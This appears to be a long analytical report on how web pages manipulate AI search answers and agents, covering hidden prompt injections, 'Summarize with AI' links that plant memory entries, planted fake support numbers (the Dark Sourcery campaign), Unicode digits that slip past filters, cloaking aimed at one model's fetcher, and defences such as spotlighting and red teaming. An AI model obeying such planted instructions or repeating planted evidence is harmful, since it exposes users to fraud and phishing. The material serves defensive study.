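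Security companies have collected individual cases, which are more alarming, as expected, because the companies pick out the worst examples. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by the research team of Palo Alto Networks, describes twelve. The most relevant is a site posing as the official page of a betting platform. Its footer contains visible instructions for AI systems to recommend it as the only trusted source. This is similar to the fraud against the traveller, since an impostor is trying to get an endorsement in an AI answer. Unit 42 does not report that any AI system recommended the site.

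Unit 42 also found a scam advertisement for "military glasses" that contained 24 hidden attempts to make an automated reviewer approve it. The ad's author had labelled the methods in the code, layer by layer. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this working on a real ad-checking system. It grades severity by the action an instruction is meant to trigger, not by the outcome, so a one-line order to delete a database counts as critical even if no system that reads web pages would have a database to delete.

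Unit 42's figures on concealment look very different from those of Khodayari and colleagues. It classes 37.8% of delivery methods as visible text. In the larger collection, fewer than 2% of instructions were confirmed as visible. The two teams drew on different material, and half of the larger collection is in headers, which inflate the hidden share. Unit 42 gives no total for the pages it counted, so there is no way to tell which picture is nearer the truth. (Its own article opens with a visible note asking AI agents not to follow the examples in it, which a careless scan would count as one more instruction.)

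Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, presents ten live cases that Forcepoint found in April 2026. Two involve payments. One of these, an order to send $5,000 through PayPal, is on a site Unit 42 also lists, so the companies' totals cannot simply be added. Other cases are hard to take as seriously as Sewani does. One page forbids the model to answer, citing copyright, and suggests a poem about corn instead. Another asks it to credit the author, mention his consulting work and say "cows" repeatedly. A third, which Sewani calls the most technically sophisticated of the ten, has an internal label containing the words "AI funnies". Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* describes several of the ten as "fairly innocuous".

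Sewani takes the repeated wording on different sites as a sign of organised tooling, but people copying a joke from one another would also produce it. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. Attempts to exploit agents that can spend money have continued. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found sites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

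Forcepoint rates an AI system that can only summarise as low risk because it cannot send money or run commands. That is reasonable for an instruction to make a PayPal transfer, but the rating does not account for the person reading the summary, who could be harmed by calling a fraudster's telephone number that appears in it.

### Buttons that ask an assistant to remember a company

Many websites now offer a "Summarize with AI" button, a link that opens an assistant such as ChatGPT or Copilot with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) found that some companies add a second request, asking the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future conversations. If stored in the assistant's memory, this second request may influence answers weeks later to questions unrelated to the original page.

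Microsoft's researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. They found 50 different requests to add material to the assistant's memory, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. The longest requests added whole passages of marketing copy. A free software package called CiteMET supplies site owners with the code, and the technology news site The Decoder names a second tool, AI Share URL Creator, that generates the links.

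The method avoids the main obstacle to indirect prompt injection, which is that a model has some reason to distrust an order inside a web page. When the user clicks the button, its text arrives as the user's own message. A search of page text for the usual phrases could also easily miss it, because the request is for the model to remember something rather than ignore its instructions.

It is less clear how well this works. Microsoft says the effect differs between assistants and has changed over time, and it could no longer reproduce several earlier reports about Copilot. It gives no success rates and does not say how many people clicked. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who signs a large contract because of a biased recommendation, are hypothetical. A fraudster could use the same kind of link to make an assistant remember a false support number, although nothing in Microsoft's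 collection did that.

### What a search for instructions cannot find

All these surveys search for wording addressed to AI systems, so they miss planted evidence, which contains no such wording. A page that gives a false phone number for an airline reads like a page that gives the real one, and a scanner could tell them apart only if it had the airline's real number. Unit 42 noticed the betting site because its owner had added a sentence for AI systems. Without that sentence, it would have been an ordinary imitation site that an AI summary could still cite.

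The scans also miss the more effective method, since hidden instructions almost never worked in SearchGEO while planted evidence often did. Eight pages per million is therefore a minimum for hidden instructions only, and campaigns to plant false contact details could be common or rare.

A different kind of scan could find some planted evidence by collecting every phone number that web pages attribute to an airline and comparing them with the list on the airline's own site. This would work for phone numbers and official addresses, but not for invented supplements or made-up rankings, because there is no authoritative record to check them against.

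## Reported frauds that used AI search answers

In September 2026, three Israeli security researchers, Dan Lasker, Ariel Simon and Naor Haziz, reported a fraud much like the one in which the traveller gets a false airline number. Their system for detecting false contact details planted on the web had found active attacks against 374 well-known brands. They call the campaign Dark Sourcery. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) attributes it to "hacker groups", so the name may cover several separate operations.

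### From planted post to phone call

The fraudsters pick something that a company's customers often need, such as cancelling a flight or finding out when a bank branch opens. They write text that appears to help and give their own telephone number, email address or phishing link as the company's. They publish it automatically and in bulk. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские эксперты* (roughly, "Israeli experts", 2026) lists posts, PDF files, reviews and pages for fake support services. Globes reports that thousands of new posts appear every day on social media and on government and university websites. Neither outlet explains how the fraudsters get their posts onto the official sites. Some public bodies let visitors upload documents or leave comments, and others may have been hacked.

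The fraudsters also use generative engine optimisation to make AI systems favour their pages. NEWSru.co.il reports that when a customer asks ChatGPT, Gemini or Google for help, the system "in some cases" retrieves one of these pages and gives the false number as the company's own. This is planted evidence because the fraudsters supply false information without breaking into the models or giving them instructions.

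A customer who calls the number reaches a professional-sounding call centre that offers to do what they wanted. The operator then asks for their card details or charges far more than the official price. Some people who overpay may never realise they were cheated. If the operator does change the flight but adds a large fee, the customer has a valid ticket and may just think the airline is expensive, so fraud statistics would not include them.

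The volume of posts probably helps the fraud. Even 2,000 posts a day, divided equally among 374 brands, would be more than five per brand. An AI system could then find the same false number in a post, a document and a review. This mix resembles the synthetic consensus that persuaded models in SearchGEO.

### Unusual characters and archived copies

Some of the planted telephone numbers contain emojis and unusual characters, which help them get past filters. Unicode, the standard computers use to store text, includes many versions of each digit, each with its own code. An ordinary 7, a 7 inside a circle and a bold mathematical 7 are different characters, although a person reads them all as seven. A filter that checks for ordinary digits, or for a specific number on a blocklist, will miss a number written with the other versions.

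Training data includes such characters, so a language model can often still work out the number. It may then write the number in ordinary digits, so people who read only the summary would not see the odd characters that might have made them suspicious of the original post. Software can convert most of these characters to ordinary digits before it searches, so the trick should work mainly against filters that skip this step.

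Removing the posts is slow because the impersonated company has to ask each site's owner to delete them, while the fraudsters publish more. A copy may also survive on archive.org, where the Internet Archive, a non-profit library, keeps old versions of web pages. The copy has its own address, so AI systems can still read it after the original is deleted.

Globes concludes that taking down individual posts is futile, which seems too strong. Each removal leaves one fewer page for an AI search system to find. If the telephone company disconnected the number in the posts, every copy would stop earning money at once, although the fraudsters could start again with a new number.

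A model might also memorise a planted support number and repeat it after every copy had gone from the web. Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out Your Real Phone Number* describes a doctoral student, Meira Gilbert, who asked Gemini about a colleague and received the colleague's private mobile number, which had appeared in an obscure forum post in 2015. The article attributes this to models memorising parts of their training data. But Gemini can also search the web, and a single answer doesn't show whether the number came from training data or a search.

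### What the figure of 374 brands counts

The researchers counted brands that fraudsters were impersonating in planted content, including the airlines Delta, Lufthansa, United, Emirates and Qatar Airways, the travel companies Airbnb and TripAdvisor, and the banks Chase, Citi and Wells Fargo. A brand could be counted even if no AI system ever retrieved the posts impersonating it, so the count does not measure how many of these brands' customers received a false phone number from an AI system, or how many called one.

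Large companies have many customers for fraudsters to target. Their real phone numbers are easy to find, but a fake one can still appear in the answer to a narrow question. Hundreds of pages might give a bank's main number, for example, while very few give the number of one branch.

The researchers sent examples to Google and OpenAI. Google classed such reports as outside its reward programme for security flaws, and OpenAI closed the report because it could not reproduce the answers. An answer that is hard to reproduce can still do harm. If a false number appeared in one answer out of twenty, an engineer who tried the question a few times would probably miss it, but about 500 of every 10,000 people who asked would see it.

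Lasker told Globes that the researchers are working to close "the systemic gap" they found, so they may have a service to sell. Anyone can look for the posts to confirm that they exist, but the researchers' possible commercial interest is a reason to want an independent count of how often AI systems repeat them.

### Earlier cases of false support numbers

In December 2025 the security company Aurascape reported finding scammers' support numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews, according to Gizmodo. Aurascape's announcement focused on travellers who try to call an airline but reach a scam call centre. Dark Sourcery is at least the second such report in ten months, and airlines are prominent in both.

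Aurascape, which sells security products for AI, argues that a single poisoned phone number "can have outsized impact" because people trust AI assistants to give them the answer. Its announcement gives no measure of that impact. Scammers now use AI answers as well as search advertisements to lead people to the same call centres, although Aurascape's chief executive, Moinul Khan, describes buying the advertisements as something they did a decade ago. A 2026 article by the company AdEx explains how fraudsters buy top placement in the results when people search for customer support.

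Some of the earlier cases are near misses. Gadget Review mentions users who almost fell for false support lines for Royal Caribbean, a cruise company, and Swiggy, an Indian food-delivery company. The false numbers had appeared ahead of the companies' real contact details. These cases are good evidence of placement and adoption, but the users noticed in time. Gadget Review also writes that AI Overviews "regularly" show scam numbers, but it gives no figure to support this.

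Reports of actual losses are newer. *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results* (Couch-Friedman, 2026) reports that scammers got Google to display false call-centre numbers and cheated travellers out of thousands of dollars. Couch-Friedman is an ombudsman columnist who takes up travellers' disputes with companies, so her cases can show that travellers lose money this way, but not how often.

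### How often AI systems give wrong numbers and risky shops

*AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, reports how often AI products gave a telephone number when asked for a company's. Perplexity and Google's AI Mode, a chat version of Google's search, gave one 99% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 97% of the time. Banks were the largest group in the test, with 30 brands and 338 queries, and the products gave a number for them 95% of the time.

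Most of the wrong numbers could be ordinary errors, so they are weak evidence of fraud. How often a product gives a number matters more to an attacker, because a product that nearly always gives one, and seldom sends the customer to the company's website, is more likely to give a planted number when it finds no better one.

*AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test that the company Podqi published in November 2026. Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity questions about 151 brands, such as where to buy the brand and whether it ships internationally. It counted answers that showed a risky site, meaning one that impersonated a real retailer, used the name of a defunct one or sold imitations. Such sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

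Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% mentioned it without comment and 9% warned the shopper. Many of the warnings came from ChatGPT, which gave one in 24% of its answers that showed a risky site. If Podqi asked each product the same number of questions, Perplexity and Gemini together gave a warning in about 3% of theirs.

Podqi found the problem most often with smaller brands and with questions about a brand's regional website, but Dark Sourcery, by Lasker and colleagues, lists famous brands. The two findings are compatible because Dark Sourcery counted the brands that fraudsters attack, while Podqi counted the answers that went wrong. Fraudsters may target large companies because they have more customers, yet succeed more often with small ones because fewer genuine pages compete with the fake ones.

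These percentages measure only exposure, since Podqi did not track whether shoppers bought anything. A site that sells imitations may still deliver them, but other sites are plainly criminal. Landymore also cites Ask Silver, a scam-checking service, which found ChatGPT recommending copies of defunct brands' websites that were designed to steal banking details. Defunct brands are convenient to impersonate because the real company is no longer there to object.

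### The man accused of posing as a 49ers player

The most detailed account of AI answers helping a fraud comes from a criminal case in the United States, although the alleged fraud did not begin with those answers. On 24 August 2026, the FBI and other agencies arrested Daejon Love, 35, and an alleged accomplice, 18, at Boise Airport in Idaho. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Oregon, announced charges of wire fraud and conspiracy against both men in *Man Posing As San Francisco 49er Charged* (2026).

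Prosecutors allege that from February 2022 Love met women, mostly through dating apps, and posed as a wealthy property investor or a San Francisco 49ers football player. He convinced many of them that the relationship was sincere. The accomplice posed as his financial adviser, and the two men showed the women fake account balances and discussed fake investments with them on three-way video calls. They allegedly told some women to take out loans. Financial records show that the men received about $1.3 million. The FBI has identified 26 victims and believes there are many more.

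A grand jury has since indicted Love for conspiracy to commit wire fraud, as reported in CBS News' *Daejon Love, man accused of posing as 49ers player, indicted*. He has pleaded not guilty and will stay in custody until his trial in December 2026, according to Newsradio WOOD's *Fake 49er Indicted In Fraud Case* (2026) and a local television report it cites. This account of the case is based on allegations by prosecutors and the FBI.

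Love allegedly put a lot of work into his online image. According to an FBI affidavit reported by the media company Revolt, he spent more than $1,160 with a maker of custom football helmets and presented other players' highlights as his own. Records also showed payments to services that sell social media followers, likes and views. *Men are larp-ing as NFL players to score dates and cash* (Hong, 2026) reports that the league and the team told investigators they had never employed him.

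Some of the women grew suspicious and looked him up. According to the court document quoted in *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), search engines and AI "occasionally stated that Love was a bonafide 49ers player". Investigators attributed this to his false social media posts. Unlike the traveller who asks for an airline's number, these women were sensibly checking a claim they doubted, and the false answer supported it.

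A search for a little-known person's name is a data void. Love's own posts would have matched the search well, and hardly anyone publishes a page saying that someone does not play for the 49ers. The evidence against him was his absence from the team's roster. A system that summarises pages mentioning a name can easily miss that, because the roster isn't one of those pages.

Love then allegedly used the error in an Instagram post, where he showed an AI Overview describing him as a wide receiver for the 49ers and said, "That's Google. That's not me, that's Google." He pointed to an injured finger to explain why he wasn't playing. A screenshot like this can mislead women who never search for him, even after Google corrects the answer.

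The court document groups search engines with AI and gives no frequency beyond "occasionally", so it is unclear how many of the 26 women saw a false AI answer or whether any would have kept their money otherwise. The document also cannot show how often checking worked, because a woman who searched, got a correct answer and stopped replying would not be among the victims. There is no sign that Love wrote his posts with AI systems in mind. He seems to have been trying to convince people, and the AI systems repeated his claims.

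### How much money people have lost

AdEx cites figures from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, showing that people reported losing $3.5 billion to impostor scams in 2025, nearly three times as much as in 2020. The total covers every way a scammer can reach someone. Part of the increase must have causes other than AI answers, because the period begins more than two years before Bing Chat launched. The published evidence doesn't show whether AI answers accounted for closer to 1% of the 2025 losses ($35 million) or 0.01% ($350,000).

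Linking a fraud to an AI search answer is difficult partly because it depends on what the victim remembers. A card statement shows which business took the money but not where the customer found its telephone number. Someone who says "I found it on Google" might mean an advertisement, an ordinary result or an AI Overview, all of which can appear on the same page. Airline customers can also encounter a fake support agent without searching. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Scammers pose as airline customer support to help with your complaints*, reports on fraudsters who look for people complaining about airlines on social media, offer to help and steal their card details.

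By the time a victim complains, the AI system may be giving a different answer, and few people take a screenshot of a phone number before they call it. Banks and consumer agencies could learn more by asking each person who reports a fraud where they found the number, with separate choices for an advertisement, an ordinary search result, an AI summary and a social media message. Some victims would not remember, and others, such as those who paid three times the proper price to change a flight, might never report it.

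## Whether users check what a summary tells them

The last factor in the estimate of expected victims is the chance that the user acts on the answer. That chance depends partly on whether users check the answer first and whether their check could reveal the fraud.

### How often people see a summary

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches through Google from a server in Virginia between 13 March and 21 April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of them. Overviews appeared for 64.7% of searches that began with a question word, such as "how" or "where", and for 9.5% of the rest.

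The rate also varied by subject, from 46.1% for hobbies and leisure to 3.5% for beauty and fashion. It was 26.6% for health, 26.2% for business and finance, 8.7% for travel and transport, and 7.5% for politics. These figures cover searches that were popular that month, more than half of which were about sport. A question about changing a booking would rarely be among them, but a traveller who types it as a full question is using the wording most likely to bring up an overview.

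Overviews appear more often when people run their own searches. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, recorded volunteers' everyday searches in the United States in January and February 2026 and found overviews on about 42% of them. That figure is probably closer to what people ordinarily see, although the volunteers were all active internet users on desktop computers who had signed up to a paid-survey website.

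### The quality of the sources

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery scored the credibility of the cited sites from 0 to 1, using an index that combines several sets of expert and public ratings of news sites. The sites cited in overviews averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all the ordinary results on the same pages. However, the gap comes from results far down the page. The first ordinary result averaged 0.777, compared with 0.740 for the overview's sources on the same searches. Someone who used to open only the top result may have been reading a slightly better source.

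Social media, video sites and forums supplied 14.2% of the overviews' citations, compared with 49.9% of the ordinary results. This should make it harder for a fraudster to get a post into an overview, but the share was higher for travel (20.0%) and shopping (25.9%). The credibility scores are less reassuring because the index covers only about 60% of the citations. A site that a fraudster registered last week would have no score, so it could not lower the average.

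The researchers also split the overviews into 98,020 separate claims and used a language model to compare each claim with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. For about 7% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the fact. For just under 3%, a cited page contradicted it, and for the rest of the unsupported claims, the cited pages disagreed with one another. Some of these failures may not be Google's, because the researchers' software could not read social media pages. If those pages had supported every claim they might have, the failure rate would have been about 5.3%.

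The other 89% of claims passed because a cited page supported them, but they could still be false. A false airline number would have passed if an overview had copied it correctly from a planted page.

### How often people open the cited pages

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) is a study by researchers at the Pew Research Center, a non-profit that studies public opinion. They analysed web browsing from March 2025 by 900 adults in the United States who had agreed to let software record it. The participants clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to a page with an AI Overview.

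In about 990 of every 1,000 visits, the user did not open a cited page from the overview. Some may still have checked the answer another way. In about 80 visits, the user next clicked an ordinary search result, and in 260 they ended the browsing session. In most of the remaining 650 or so, they searched Google again or went to a site that the results page had not listed. Some of these people were probably checking what they had read, and others had moved on. The researchers counted a session as over when the user left the browser for five seconds, so the 260 could include people who had tapped a telephone number to call it.

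Users may have opened a cited page in slightly more than 1% of visits, because the researchers counted only the first three links in each overview. They also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, by which time some overviews may have cited different sites. Even if the true figure were 5%, users would have left the cited pages unopened in 95% of visits.

Users clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits when Google showed an AI overview and in 15% when it didn't. This comparison can't show that overviews reduce clicks, because the kinds of searches that get overviews differ from those that don't. Agarwal and Sen tested the cause directly by giving volunteers a browser extension. For 374 of them, chosen at random, it removed every overview before they saw it. Another 396 saw Google as usual.

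Among searches that triggered an overview, 72% in the ordinary group ended without a click to an outside site, compared with 54% in the group whose overviews had been removed. Overviews reduced clicks per search from 0.61 to 0.38, a drop of 38%, which Agarwal (2026) later revised to 39.8%. Almost all of the effect came from overviews at the top of the page, where more than 80% of overviews appear. Removing overviews made no difference to people's satisfaction with their searches, and more than 95% of people in both groups either noticed no change or were unsure.

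An overview therefore prevents some visits to web pages where people might have noticed an odd domain or a different telephone number. But some of those visits would not have been checks, because many people who clicked when they had no overview were looking for the answer for the first time, not confirming one they already had.

Users of chat assistants also seem to open few sources. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 undergraduates to question nine assistants and judge how accurate the answers were. Students interacted with references most often when using ChatGPT, hovering over about 22% of them and clicking on about 12%. Average satisfaction was still mostly above 4 out of 5, and it was high even for assistants such as Qwen, whose references the researchers had rated the least accurate of the nine.

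Twelve students are too few for precise estimates, and the assistants date from July 2025. The students also had little reason to care whether an answer about autumn leaves was right. But the researchers had told them to judge accuracy, which gave them more reason to look at the sources than most people have.

### Checking without a click

Some people check a summary by reading the rest of the results page. In *An Eye Tracking Study*, Allawati, McKay and colleagues (2026) recorded where 36 people looked while completing ten search tasks on copies of Google results pages. On average, participants spent about 27 seconds looking at the AI Overview and 15 seconds on the ordinary results, which contained nearly three times as many words.

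Of the 33 participants who wrote comments about trust, 15 trusted the ordinary results more, 12 trusted the overview more, and 6 had mixed views or saw no difference. Eight mentioned a need to check the overview, and some of them had used the ordinary results to confirm it. Counts of clicks on cited pages don't include this kind of checking. The study may have encouraged it, because the researchers had removed the source links from the overviews.

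Some respondents to the survey in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) said they ran another Google search or asked somebody they knew to check AI output. One said they often followed the links, specifically for consequential tasks. Another objected that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI." People may check less often than they say they do.

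Checking a summary against the ordinary search results works well when most of those results are honest. But for a narrow question, such as the phone number of one bank branch, several results may be posts by the same fraudster. The reader would then see the false number again and become more confident in it. Some of the women who looked up the supposed 49ers player may have had the same problem.

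### What citations do to trust

A citation can make a summary more convincing even when nobody opens it. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested this on a representative sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read real AI Overview text about nine public issues, including vaccines, inflation and gun control, and rated how much they trusted it. The researchers randomly varied whether the text appeared as an AI answer or an ordinary search result, and some of the AI answers included references.

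People trusted the same text slightly less on average when they believed AI had written it. This result is less certain than the others because it was the only one whose statistical significance changed in a further check. Adding references increased trust in the AI answers, and broken or invented references increased it about as much as valid ones. The effect was larger among people without a college degree.

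Coloured highlighting showing the model's confidence in each passage reduced trust, even when some of the text was marked as high-confidence. An explanation of how AI search works made no difference on average. Participants with more trust in the answers clicked more often but spent less time evaluating them.

A broken link is one of the easiest bad citations to catch, since users only have to click it. A planted page is harder to catch because it loads normally and contains the same claim as the summary. Li and Aral did not test planted pages, but if broken links raise trust as much as valid ones, there is little reason to expect links to planted pages to raise it less. Clicking can also put users at risk, because a link to a phishing site exposes them to the attack.

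### How a one-sided summary changes opinions

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) measured how far a slanted summary could change people's minds. The researchers showed 2,004 US adults an imitation search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. Four-fifths of participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of those results, which GPT-4o had written under instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms. The summary appeared at the top or in the middle of the page.

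Participants then answered questions on six-point scales. The table shows how far the average answer moved towards the summary's position, compared with people who saw no summary. The figure in brackets is the effect size, the difference between the groups divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

| Outcome | Summary of benefits only | Summary of harms only |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the product or practice | 0.38 points (0.25) | 0.40 points (0.27) |
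| Intention to use it | 0.15 points (0.09), not significant | 0.35 points (0.21) |
| View on restricting it | 0.06 points (0.04), not significant | 0.34 points (0.23) |

These effects are small. With an effect size of 0.25, there is about a 57% chance that a randomly chosen person who saw the summary would have a more favourable attitude than a randomly chosen person who did not. The chance would be 50% if the summary had no effect. A small average shift could still matter commercially if millions of people saw the same summary.

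Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than those in the middle. The difference was 0.26 points for harms and 0.15 for benefits, although the benefits result was not significant on its own. Position had no clear effect on intentions or policy views.

Summaries of benefits reliably improved attitudes only among people who rated their general trust in AI above about 3.4 out of 6. They also had more effect on people who knew little about the subject. But participants reported their trust and familiarity after seeing the page, so the summary may have influenced their answers.

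Everything in the summary was also in the results below it, and a third of those results supported the opposite side. Summarizing only one side was enough to change participants' opinions. A planted page that led an AI system to mention only a product's advantages might have a similar effect, but this experiment can't show how large it would be. Participants could not click on the results, had no decision of their own to make and answered immediately after reading.

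### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have shown people AI search summaries corrupted by planted web pages and measured whether they noticed or acted on the false claim. Researchers have usually inserted the error or bias into the AI's answer themselves. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists earlier experiments that used incorrect answers and misinformation written by AI.

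*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) is one of the closest tests of whether users check what an AI tells them. Participants used an AI assistant to find information in videos, and the assistant sometimes gave false but plausible answers. When the video was long, up to 51.3% of participants accepted the false answer without checking it against the video. Their confidence in their answers averaged 4.5 out of 5 and hardly changed between conditions. These participants could have found every error by checking the original video, but someone who checks a summary against a planted page could not.

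People also miss errors when checking is their main task. In *HANSEL* (2026), participants verified answers from a web agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on websites. When the agent was wrong, they submitted the correct answer in 60.7% of trials. With a tool that displayed the agent's evidence, the figure was 67.9%, but the difference was not statistically significant. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) cites an earlier study in which explanations written by a language model even made people more likely to accept false claims.

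Other researchers have tested deliberate manipulation. In an experiment with 120 people, *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) found that appeals to authority influenced people most and took the longest to wear off, which is a reason to worry about planted pages with forged credentials. According to *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026), Salvi and colleagues found that assistants with a promotional goal can influence which products people choose. But in that experiment, whoever set up the assistant gave it the goal, while a fraudster has to influence the assistant through a web page.

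None of these results gives the chance that someone will ring a false number. In the invented airline example, raising that chance from one in twenty to one in two would increase the number of callers from 2.5 to 25:

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 25

Researchers could measure whether users check a summary without putting anyone at risk. They could invent a company, give volunteers a reason to contact it, and show some of them a summary with a false phone number that plays a recorded message. They would then track who called the number, who looked elsewhere first, and where they looked.

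### Which checks can reveal a fraud

Lawyers have argued in court that users can check an AI answer for themselves. How much checking protects users depends on what is wrong with the answer.

| Problem with the summary | What the reader finds by opening the cited page |
|---|---|
| The model invented or misread a telephone number | A different number, or none |
| A hidden instruction changed the answer | Visible text that does not support the answer |
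| A forum post or help page gives a false number | The same false number |
| An imitation of the company's site gives a false number | The same false number, with the company's logo |
| The citation is a phishing link | A fake page that asks for a password or card details |

Opening the source page therefore works best against ordinary errors and hidden instructions, and only if the reader looks for the specific claim, since a summary can cite a genuine page that contradicts it. If the evidence on the page was planted, the reader can learn at most who published the page. An anonymous forum post is a poor source for an airline's phone number, but a reputable domain doesn't guarantee that the number is real, because the fraudsters behind Dark Sourcery also post on government and university websites.

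An independent check uses a source that the fraudster could not have written or changed. A bank customer can use the phone number on the back of their card or in the bank's app. A traveller can use the airline's app, if it is already on their phone, or the contact details in their booking confirmation. Someone who knows the company's web address can type it in or open a bookmark instead of following a link in the summary.

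Some checks seem independent but still rely on what the attacker says or has posted. A second AI assistant may read the same planted page, as Google and ChatGPT both did with the hot dog article. Searching for the phone number is likely to bring up the posts that contain it. Asking the person who answers the phone whether they work for the airline is useless. If that person asks for card details or quotes a surprising fee, the traveller can hang up, find the price in the airline's app and call the number given there.

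The same approach works for warnings. If a summary reports a new device on the user's account, the user can open the account settings directly instead of using the link, code or phone number in the warning. Nobody should run a command because a summary of a web page recommends it.

New customers are harder to protect because they have no card, booking or app to check a summary against. They can look up an investment company in the financial regulator's register or ask a pharmacist about a supplement. Both take longer than reading a summary, so they make most sense before paying or making a decision about health. Many small shops and new products are not in any official register, and a shopper may be unable to tell a real one from an invented one.

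## Technical defences and how well they have been tested

Users can seldom spot planted evidence by opening a cited page, so most of the protection has to come from the search system. The company that runs it can intervene at every step, from choosing which pages to index to displaying the answer. The table shows how far each defence could protect users against attacks through the three routes into an answer.

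| Defence | Instructions to the model | Planted evidence | Harmful links and images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding spam and known malicious sites | Stops those on pages already identified | Stops that on pages already identified | Stops links to reported sites |
| Removing text that people can't see | Stops hidden instructions, not visible ones | Stops hidden facts only | Stops hidden links only |
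| Marking retrieved text as data | Makes obedience less likely | No effect | Helps only if an instruction put them there |
| Training models to ignore instructions | Makes obedience less likely | No effect | Helps only if an instruction put them there |
| Testing whether sources are independent | Little effect | Weakens false agreement, but not a single page without rivals | Little effect |
| Checking contact details against verified records | Stops false contact details | Stops false contact details, not other claims | Stops links to imitations of listed companies |
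| Limiting what the interface displays | Stops some of the harm, but not false text | No effect on false text | Stops automatic image loading and reported links, not new phishing sites |

### From the index to the model

Keeping bad pages out of the index, or low in the results, works well against older tricks. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (Zheng, Zhao and Yang, 2026) cites a finding by Pei Chen and colleagues (a different team from SearchGEO's) that AI search engines filtered out 98.2% of traditional search spam during retrieval. Text tailored to language models still reached the summarising step. Fraudsters can also post on sites that no search company would exclude, such as the government and university websites used by those behind Dark Sourcery.

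To remove hidden text, software has to load a page with its styling, as a browser does, and discard whatever a visitor would not see. This would have caught the white-on-white instruction on Saxton's council page. But it would also discard text that legitimate sites hide, such as answers that appear when a visitor clicks on a question, and image descriptions for blind people. A less drastic option is to keep the page's structure, which in Khodayari and colleagues' tests made models less likely to obey instructions.

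Neither method helps much against cloaking, in which AI systems get a different page from human visitors. Willison (2026) describes an attack on Claude that appeared only to visitors identifying themselves as Claude's page-fetching software. An attacker could put the instruction in plain view on that version, and a person who checked the same address would find nothing wrong.

Once the text reaches the model, the system can mark it as data. Google surrounds retrieved content with reminders to carry out the user's task and ignore any other instructions. The Hacker News (2025) describes special markers that Google inserts into untrusted text such as emails, a technique known as spotlighting. Florian (2025), in *Google DeepMind reveals new strategy to defend Gemini 2.5 AI*, reports that simple defences worked well against fixed attacks but less well against attackers who adapted to them.

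Developers also train models to resist attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) uses automated red teaming, in which software constantly attacks Gemini to find weaknesses, and trains Gemini to ignore instructions embedded in data. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar process for the agent in its Atlas browser. An attacking model proposes an injection, a simulator shows how the agent would respond, and the attacking model revises the injection. One attack found this way hid an instruction in an email. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks and released the new version to all Atlas users.

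None of these defences checks whether a page is true. A search system could look for signs that agreeing pages have a common origin, such as shared wording, domains registered days apart, or citations that all lead back to one page. Discounting those pages would weaken attacks that use synthetic consensus or citation chains. However, honest pages also share origins. Dozens of travel sites may have copied an airline's real phone number from the airline's website, so the system has to judge the original source instead of penalising every copy.

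*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier defence called RobustRAG, in which the model responds to each retrieved passage separately and software combines the responses. This makes it harder for one page to dominate the answer, but it offers little protection in a data void, where the attacker may have written most of the pages.

Contact details are easier to check because a correct answer exists. Before displaying an airline's telephone number, a system could convert unusual characters to ordinary digits and compare the result with a record that the airline controls. This would work whether the false number came from a hidden instruction, a forum post or the model's own mistake. But if the record lacked a bank branch or a shop that opened last week, a strict system would withhold a real number. Google's and OpenAI's accounts of their injection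 defences describe checks on links but not on telephone numbers, and nobody appears to have published a test of a telephone number check.

### Limits on links and images

According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Gemini does not display images from external URLs. It also removes links that Google's Safe Browsing service flags as suspicious and notifies the user. These measures cover the Gemini app and Google's workplace products, such as Gmail and Docs. The document does not mention AI Overviews.

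Blocking images stops the automatic leak that made EchoLeak possible. Checkmarx, a security company, points out that an ordinary link can still send private information in its address if the user clicks it. Tenable observed several of Gemini's restrictions from outside, including routing links through a Google address first, but found that they did not cover every way data could leave.

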